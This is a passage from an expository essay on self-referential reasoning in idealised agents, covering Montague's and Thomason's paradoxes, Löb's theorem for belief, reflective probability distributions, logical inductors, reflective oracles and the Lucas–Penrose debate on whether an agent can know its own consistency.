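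Later work connects such markets to decisions. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) interprets the result about efficient traders as a precise form of the *efficient market hypothesis*, which says roughly that prices already reflect the available information. It also discusses a related design, the *boundedly rational inductive agent*, which gives each decision to the trader that bids the most for it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) relates logical induction to programs that cooperate with another program only if they can prove a certain statement within a fixed budget. These programs treat a statement they nearly had time to prove the same as one they have no reason to believe, whereas a market would price the two differently.

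## An agent with beliefs about its own beliefs

A program can compute what a computable agent accepts at step t, so "the agent accepts A at step t" is a sentence of arithmetic that PA proves or refutes by a finite calculation. An agent that tries to decide arithmetic must therefore also decide sentences about its own beliefs. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) gives examples of such beliefs, including "I believe that some of my beliefs are false" and "I do not believe this very sentence".

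The diagonal lemma turns the last example into arithmetic. It gives a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "the agent does not accept S at step 100". At that step, the agent has three options:

- If it accepts S, then S is false, and PA refutes it.
- If it accepts only the negation of S, then S is true, and the agent has rejected a theorem.
- If it accepts neither, then S is a theorem that the agent has not yet accepted.

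So the agent cannot settle S correctly at step 100, but it can at step 101, by calculating what it accepted at step 100.

The agent cannot correct its limit beliefs at a later step. Suppose its beliefs settle on a completion C of PA, and let L be a sentence equivalent to "C does not contain L". If C contains L, then L is false. If C does not contain L, then L is true and C contains its negation. Either way, the agent is wrong about L, and so about its own final beliefs. C is still consistent, because it can contain a sentence and also the false claim that C does not contain that sentence. For an agent that only lists the theorems of PA, L is Gödel's sentence, and the agent avoids the error because it lists neither L nor its negation.

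### Principles that cannot hold together

Richard Montague proved in 1963 that two natural principles about knowledge conflict in any theory that contains Q:

- If the agent knows A, then A is true.
- If the theory proves A, then it also proves that the agent knows A.

Let D be equivalent to "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know D. This argument is a proof of D, so by the second principle the agent knows D, which is a contradiction.

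Beliefs can be false, so the first principle is too strong for them. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that a weaker set of principles still fails:

1. The agent believes every theorem, including those about its own beliefs.
2. If it believes A and "if A, then B", it believes B.
3. If it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
4. It believes every sentence of the form "if I believe A, then A".

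An agent that meets all four conditions and accepts the axioms of Q believes every sentence, including 0 = 1. This follows from Löb's theorem, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) derives for belief. For any sentence A, the proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if I believe ψ, then A".

- By the first three principles, the agent believes "if I believe ψ, then I believe A". Believing ψ would mean believing both "if I believe ψ, then A" and "I believe ψ".
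- It also believes "if I believe A, then A". So it believes "if I believe ψ, then A", which is ψ.
- Since it believes ψ, it believes that it believes ψ, and therefore it believes A.

The proof uses principle 4 only for the sentence A. When A is 0 = 1, that instance amounts to "I do not believe 0 = 1", which is the agent's belief in its own consistency. An agent that meets the first three principles and believes itself consistent is therefore inconsistent, which is the second incompleteness theorem with belief in place of proof.

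The agents in earlier sections each lack at least one principle. An agent that lists the theorems of PA lacks the fourth principle. The completion that starts from Con(PA) contains the claim that it is consistent, but lacks the third.

Ahrenbach points out that S5 and KD45, the most common logics of knowledge and belief, become inconsistent if their language can express ψ. Their defenders can exclude such sentences. Ahrenbach objects that these logics already use self-reference to define common knowledge, as in "A holds, and everybody knows this sentence". But that definition causes no inconsistency, because it never makes a sentence depend on someone not knowing it. An agent that decides arithmetic, however, cannot exclude ψ, because the diagonal lemma supplies it, so the agent has to restrict the principles instead. Bolander constructs provably consistent introspective theories by graphing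 which sentences depend on which.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 draft by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, gives up exact self-knowledge and keeps almost everything else. MIRI described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The draft adds a symbol for the agent's own probability function P to the language, so that "P(A) < 1/2" is a sentence with a probability of its own. Ideally, P would satisfy this condition for all rational numbers a and b:

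a < P(A) < b if and only if P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why no coherent P satisfies this condition. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) < 1, the agent is certain that P(G) < 1, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, the agent is certain of G, and therefore certain that P(G) < 1, so by the other direction of the condition P(G) < 1.

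The draft keeps only one direction, the *reflection principle*:

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

The strict inequalities in the reflection principle allow an agent to be certain of A without being certain that P(A) is exactly 1. The agent must still be certain that P(A) is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. This matters because *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that even a minimal theory of probability becomes inconsistent with the added axiom "if I am certain of A, then I am certain that I am certain of A".

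Now let H be equivalent to "P(H) < 1/2".

- If P(H) < 1/2, the agent is certain of this, and therefore certain of H. So P(H) = 1, a contradiction.
- If P(H) > 1/2, the agent is certain of this, and therefore certain that H is false. So P(H) = 0, a contradiction.

P(H) must therefore be exactly 1/2, and this value causes no contradiction. The agent is certain that P(H) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within every smaller interval around 1/2. But an interval that ends at 1/2 and excludes its endpoints does not contain 1/2, so the principle does not make the agent certain whether P(H) is below 1/2. The agent gives probability 1/2 to "P(H) < 1/2", which is false. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* discusses a similar sentence with a threshold of 30%, and describes the agent as 30% confident that its probability is a tiny bit below the threshold and 70% confident that it is a tiny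 bit above.

An agent that accepts or rejects every sentence outright cannot meet the principle, because P(H) can be neither 0 nor 1.

### Why such probabilities exist

The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that send each point to a set of points. Here the points are the coherent probability functions over PA in the extended language. For each function P, let F(P) be the set of coherent functions that are certain of every statement of the form "a < P(A) < b" that is true of P. The theorem gives a P that belongs to F(P). This P is certain of these statements about itself, so it meets the reflection principle.

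The coherent functions form a space of the kind that Kakutani's theorem requires. It remains to check three conditions:

- *F(P) is never empty.* Take the ordinary numbers and let the new symbol stand for P. All the required statements are true in this structure, so the function that gives probability 1 to whatever is true there belongs to F(P).
- *F(P) contains every mixture of its members.* If two functions are certain of a statement, so is any weighted average of them.
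- *Membership survives limits.* Suppose that P₁, P₂, ... approach P, that Q₁, Q₂, ... approach Q, and that each Qₙ belongs to F(Pₙ). If P(A) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(A) for all large n. Those Qₙ are then certain that it does, and so is Q. Therefore Q belongs to F(P).

The third condition would fail if the intervals included their endpoints. The numbers 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001, ... approach 1/2, so the interval from 0 to 1/2 would contain their limit but none of the numbers themselves. Q₁, Q₂, ... could then all be certain that the value lies outside the interval, even though the limit lies inside it.

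### What the reflective agent gets wrong

The weaker principle still implies that P(G) = 1, where G is the sentence "P(G) < 1". The agent is therefore certain that P(G) is less than 1, but for each n it is also certain that P(G) is greater than 1 − 1/n. Any number below 1 is at most 1 − 1/n for some n, so the agent is certain that P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n for some n. But it gives this inequality probability 0 for each particular n, which violates Gaifman's condition.

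Even if the agent started from true arithmetic instead of PA, and so was right about every sentence of the original language, it would still be certain of G, which is false. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* credits this result to Benya Fallenstein and presents it as the claim that the structures containing only the ordinary numbers have total probability 0. It also describes a way to spread the probability over just these structures, if the probability of infinitely many separate sets taken together need not equal the sum of their probabilities. The resulting function still violates Gaifman's condition for G, so this changes how we interpret the agent's probabilities but doesn't correct its mistake. Some logicians accept such mistakes. *Infinitesimally False* argues that it was too hasty to abandon a promising theory of truth only because it is ω-inconsistent.

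The agent also cannot believe that it meets the reflection principle. Let R be the sentence "P is coherent and meets the reflection principle for every sentence and every interval". The argument that P(G) = 1 assumes only R, so R implies that G is false. Suppose the agent gave R a probability of 0.01. Then P(G) would be at most 0.99, and by the reflection principle the agent would be certain that P(G) < 1. But G is the sentence "P(G) < 1", so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. The same argument works for any positive probability, so P(R) = 0.

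*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the claim in its title. The background was a plan to build an agent that gives its own reflection principle a small probability and becomes more confident in it through repeated conditioning. An agent that starts at probability 0 cannot become more confident this way.

### A limit-computable version

A reflective P is coherent over PA, so no program computes it, and Kakutani's theorem gives no way to find it. But *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, describes one, developed with Sam Eisenstat, that an agent can reach in the limit by revising its estimates. The distribution needs no new symbol, because "P" now abbreviates an arithmetical description of the program that produces the probabilities.

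This creates a new difficulty. PA says nothing about a new symbol, but it might prove facts about the program's output that contradict some of the statements in the fixed-point argument. F(P) could then be empty. The program, which has a halting oracle and access to its own code, prevents this in its first step:

1. It checks whether PA proves that its output will not fit some finite pattern. If there is such a proof, the program produces output that fits the pattern.
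2. If there is no such proof, it uses the oracle to complete a theory stating that some function is coherent and reflective. It then outputs the probabilities that the completion assigns to that function.

If step 1 found a proof, PA would have proved something false about the program. PA is sound, so no such proof exists. PA therefore cannot rule out any finite pattern of output, F(P) is never empty, and the theory in step 2 is consistent. A program with a halting oracle can carry out both steps, so the probabilities are limit-computable.

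The method also leaves the agent knowing little about itself. Since PA cannot rule out any finite pattern of output, an agent that reasons from PA cannot predict even one of its own probabilities. A reply to the post suggests that this may not matter much, because the agent could observe its outputs and condition on them.

*Reflective oracles* apply the same idea to programs that flip coins. Such an oracle answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above a given number, and the program may consult the oracle about itself. For example, a program can query the oracle on whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the number in the question, so it can answer yes half the time, and the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. *A Formal Solution to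 the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses this approach for agents that learn to play games against each other, and for an agent that predicts its own actions instead of planning them.

### Betting on one's own prices

A logical inductor, the market-based agent of Garrabrant and colleagues, sets new prices every day, so each day has its own liar sentence. The liar sentence for day n, Hₙ, is equivalent to "the price of Hₙ on day n is below 1/2". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price converges to 1/2 as n grows.

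If the price were below 0.45 on infinitely many of these days, Hₙ would be true on each of them. A trader could buy a share for less than 45 cents, wait until the deductive process had calculated the price and proved Hₙ, and collect $1. If the price were above 0.55 infinitely often, Hₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could profit by selling. The agent must prevent both kinds of profit.

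A trader gains almost nothing from prices very close to 1/2, because its strategy must be continuous. It cannot buy a whole share at 0.4999 and sell one at 0.5001. Each Hₙ is either true or false, and its price moves to 1 or 0 once the deductive process proves or disproves it.

The agent knows its other prices with the same limited precision. Suppose an efficient program writes down a sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, A₃, ..., and Aₙ costs 70 cents on day n. For large n, the sentence "Aₙ costs between 69 and 71 cents on day n" then costs nearly $1 on that day. If Aₙ costs 80 cents instead, the sentence costs almost nothing. The theorem does not cover prices within a small margin of 69 or 71 cents, but this margin shrinks to 0 over time. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the agent comes to trust its future prices, in the sense that its current price for Aₙ approaches its own estimate of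 what Aₙ will cost on a chosen later day.

The agent also learns to trust PA, but only for proofs of limited length. For any computable function f, let Cₙ be the statement that no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols. The probability the agent gives Cₙ on day n converges to 1, however fast f grows. The same holds for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can recognise. This includes set theory, if it is consistent, even though PA cannot prove that set theory is consistent.

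A simple rule that treats every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction would do as well on these sentences. But if an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the market's price for "the n-th theory is inconsistent" on day n converges to 1, even if the shortest contradiction in each theory is far too long to find by then. The agent still remains uncertain about Con(PA), as it does about every other undecidable sentence.

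### Knowing that one is consistent

J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that the mind is not a machine, and Roger Penrose later developed related arguments. Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge* quotes a 1996 talk in which Lucas put the argument as two examinations. A machine presented as a model of the mind fails the first if its proponent cannot vouch for its consistency. If the proponent can, the machine fails the second, because we then know that its Gödel sentence is true and that the machine cannot prove it.

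*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians do not find anti-mechanist arguments fully convincing, but disagree about where the arguments go wrong. Putnam objects that a person can prove only "if the machine is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true", which the machine can also prove.

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues instead that a machine can prove its own consistency. He replaces Con(PA), which PA cannot prove, with the infinite series of sentences "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA", one for each number n. A program constructs a PA proof of each sentence, and PA proves that the program always succeeds. Artemov considers this a proof of consistency in Hilbert's original sense and concludes that it refutes the Lucas–Penrose argument.

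But a much simpler program also has this property. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of a contradiction. If not, it writes out the check as a proof, and if so, it derives the required sentence from the contradiction. PA can prove that one of these always works. The same method works for PA with not-Con(PA) added, a theory that proves its own inconsistency. Artemov answers a related worry by saying that the assurance comes from an informal argument for consistency, and that formalising this argument in PA only confirms that it uses no further assumptions. An agent whose only evidence is the formal result would have little reason to feel reassured.

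A trial-and-error agent can vouch for itself in another way. Mathematicians revise their axioms. Gottlob Frege, for example, relied on a principle about collections until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it. Allen Hazen therefore suggested that Jeroslow's experimental logics might model the mathematical mind better than a fixed list of axioms does.

Suppose the agent starts from pure logic, takes the axioms of PA as its proposals, and drops any axiom that contradicts the earlier ones it has kept. PA proves by induction that the axioms the agent keeps are consistent. Since PA is in fact consistent, the agent never drops an axiom, and its final beliefs are exactly the theorems of PA. They include the sentence "my final beliefs are consistent". This is compatible with the second incompleteness theorem because the agent cannot prove that it will keep all the axioms. If it could,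 it would also prove Con(PA).

Lucas's second examination is harder to set for an agent that completes PA by trial and error. The examiner can write down the sentence L, "the agent's final beliefs do not include this sentence", but knowing that those beliefs are consistent does not show that L is true. The agent may end up accepting L, in which case L is false. To find out whether it does, the examiner would have to know the agent's final view of L, and there is no general method for telling when a view is final.

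Kaså (2017), in *Truth and Proof in the Long Run*, examines what experimental logics contribute to this debate. Kaså finds the Lucas–Penrose argument unpersuasive and sees some merit in the model, but doubts that it does much to establish knowable self-consistency. The example with PA's axioms gives one reason for doubt. The agent's proof covers whatever survives revision, so it would work just as well if the agent had proposed 0 = 1. The proof does not show that the agent's present beliefs are consistent, or that any particular axiom will survive. Lucas could reply that mathematicians claim to know that the axioms of PA are consistent as they stand, which is a stronger claim. A defender of the model can answer that this confidence is provisional too, as Frege's turned out to be.
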